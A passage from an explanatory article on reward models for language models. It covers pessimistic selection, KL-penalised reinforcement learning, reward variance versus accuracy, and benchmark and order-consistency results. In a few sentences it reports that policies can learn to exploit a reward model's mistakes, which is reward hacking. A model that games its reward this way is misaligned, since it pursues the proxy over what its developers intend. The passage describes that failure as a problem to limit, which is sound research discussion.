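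Ordinary measures of fit would not reveal the problem. The mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps over the 10,000 comparisons is only about 0.001, because the badly estimated gap appears in just one of them. The fit also puts responses 1 and 2 in the right order, so its accuracy on new comparisons from the same source would be close to the maximum possible, even though it misorders four of the six pairs. Checking the full order would have exposed the mistake, but only if the test had included pairs that the annotators rarely compared.

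Zhu and colleagues propose choosing cautiously. Their pessimistic method considers all the weights that are plausible given the data, and picks the response whose lowest plausible reward is highest. For a single prompt, this amounts to maximising

$$\hat\theta^{\top}(x_i - v) - c\,\sqrt{(x_i - v)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x_i - v)}.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the features of response $i$, and $v$ is a reference point. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^{\top}$ over the comparisons, where $z$ is the difference between the features of the two responses compared. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes $\Sigma$ invertible if it isn't already. The constant $c$ is proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

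With response 3 as the reference, response 4 incurs almost no penalty because it differs only in the well-measured feature. The penalty for responses 1 and 2 stays large because they differ in the feature measured by only one answer. The method therefore picks response 4 once there are enough comparisons, and its loss shrinks at the same rate as $c$.

But the choice of reference matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data, which in this example is response 2 because it appears in every comparison. The large penalty would then fall on responses 3 and 4, and the method would pick response 1 or 2. Their guarantee is useful only if the data accurately measure the difference between the best response and the reference, so caution can't make up for missing comparisons between the good responses and the bad ones.

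### Reinforcement learning needs gaps as well as order

In reinforcement learning, the reward model doesn't pick a response directly. It changes how often the language model, or policy, writes each one. As Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that simply maximises the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy:

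$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhu and colleagues regard such penalties as a practical form of pessimism. The policy that maximises this objective writes each response with a probability proportional to

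$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The result therefore depends on the size of the reward gaps and on what the original policy writes, as well as on the order.

Suppose the original policy produces A once in 100 attempts and B, C and D 33 times each. Suppose also that X and Y each assign the same four numbers as the true rewards, but in their own order, and let $\tau = 0.5$.

| Rewards used for training | Average true reward afterwards |
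|---|---|
| No training | 0.41 |
| True rewards | 0.68 |
| True rewards divided by ten | 0.43 |
| Model X | 0.18 |
| Model Y | 0.71 |

Training with reward model X makes the policy much worse, even though X was perfect for best-of-4. X ranks A correctly, but the policy hardly ever writes A, and X ranks the other three in reverse order.

Y does slightly better than the true rewards. It gives the highest reward to B, which the policy already writes a third of the time, so the policy doesn't have to change as much. With a much weaker penalty, the true rewards would do better because the policy would eventually settle on A.

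Dividing the true rewards by ten keeps every pair in the right order but removes nearly all the benefit. Reducing $\tau$ by the same factor would restore the benefit. But no single value of $\tau$ can compensate for a reward model that separates some responses well and gives others almost equal rewards.

Razin and colleagues studied how such small gaps slow training down. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses. They proved that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

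$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Suppose, for example, that a policy writes two responses equally often. With rewards of 1 and 0 the variance is 0.25, and with 0.51 and 0.49 it is 0.0001. The order is the same, but with the smaller gap and no penalty, a simple policy with one adjustable number per response takes 50 times as long to shift by any given amount. The general bound guarantees only a factor of about 14, because it also covers much more complicated policies.

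Accuracy alone therefore cannot identify the better reward model for training. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. They also construct one that orders almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast, because it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others. The second result assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for every possible response, which no real language model has.

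In their experiments, they trained a policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback and treated the scores of an existing reward model as the truth. The reward models differed in whether their training pairs came from the policy itself or from the responses in the UltraFeedback dataset. They put all the rewards on the same scale before measuring variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
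|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True rewards, with gaps reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True rewards | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with reduced gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true rewards. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

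The negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful. The comparison included only a few reward models, and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With a learned reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and can start to fall as the policy learns to exploit the model's mistakes. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with more accurate models usually reached a given true reward while staying closer to the original policy.

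Reward variance depends on the policy too. When the same team trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own reward, but that did not carry over to the true reward.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts results from reinforcement learning much less reliably than results from best-of-n sampling. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after training.

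The problem remains with the newer benchmark. *RewardBench 2* used each of 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. These roughly matched the 60.3 scored by a policy trained with direct preference optimisation on the same preference data.

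In Melikidze and colleagues' labelling experiment, the reward models scored within the range of this plateau whether the pairs came from the best selection rule, random selection or the two low-regret rules. The settings differ, so this is not proof, but the best rule's 6-point lead over random selection may improve best-of-n while making little difference to a trained policy.

The plateau applied only when the reward model started from the same version of the language model as the policy and learned from the same prompts. Otherwise, the trained policy was often much worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved it. The same pattern appeared with a weaker penalty, and other benchmarks predicted reinforcement learning results equally poorly. Either low reward variance or low accuracy on the policy's responses could explain the pattern, but the experiment did not separate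 the two.

### The case for learning the whole order

The strongest argument for a full ordering is that a reward model may have to pick the best response from any set. It can pick correctly from every set only if it orders every pair correctly, because each pair is itself a possible set. A model that correctly identifies the single best response overall may still pick wrongly from sets that don't contain it.

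Ordering the whole range of responses well matters because developers often collect labels before they know all the uses. The same labels may train a reward model for best-of-n now and a data filter later. The relevant responses also change within a single reinforcement learning run, since a weak policy mostly produces low-ranked responses and produces higher-ranked ones as it improves.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make order the goal of reward modelling. They call a learned reward $\hat r$ order consistent if, for any two responses with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

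$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0.$$

Such a reward may stretch or compress the true reward, as long as a higher true reward always corresponds to a higher learned reward. Accurate preference probabilities are then unnecessary.

The paper also gives a bound on how well a model must match the true order, based on how often it agrees with the annotators, but the conditions are too strict for ordinary preference data. The bound guarantees that at least 90 per cent of pairs are in the right order only if the model agrees with the annotators on more than 99.9 per cent of comparisons. No model can agree that often with annotators who pick the better response 75 per cent of the time.

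Sun and colleagues tested whether probabilities matter by comparing Bradley-Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers. A classifier takes each response separately and predicts whether it won its comparison, and its output serves as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators, the classifiers generally did better, although Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. So a reward model can choose good responses without the Bradley-Terry formula.

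These tests don't show that a full ordering is useful, because they measured the true reward of the response each model picked out of 500, which doesn't depend on how the model orders the other 499.

The definition of order consistency also covers responses to different prompts. This matters when developers filter a whole dataset with one cutoff, because a reward model that only orders responses correctly within each prompt could keep bad responses to easy prompts and discard good responses to hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, even for choosing the best of 500 responses to one prompt. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. However, the tests did not include filtering, and they used simulated annotators. People may find it harder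 to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a proof.

A reward model can put every response in the right order and still be wrong about which of two language models is better on average. Suppose one language model always writes B, with a true reward of 0.9, and another writes A half the time and D half the time, for an average of 0.5. A reward model that gives A, B, C and D rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 has the right order, but gives the first language model 0.4 and the second 0.5. Comparing averages also requires the gaps between rewards to be right. Researchers who use one reward model to judge the results of another rely on such averages.

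Zhao and Jun also favour learning the whole order, but they call the effect of reward-model performance on the final language model an open question. None of the experiments described here trained reward models that were equally accurate at the top of the order but differed in accuracy lower down, then compared them in filtering and reinforcement learning. Such an experiment would directly measure the value of getting the rest of the order right.
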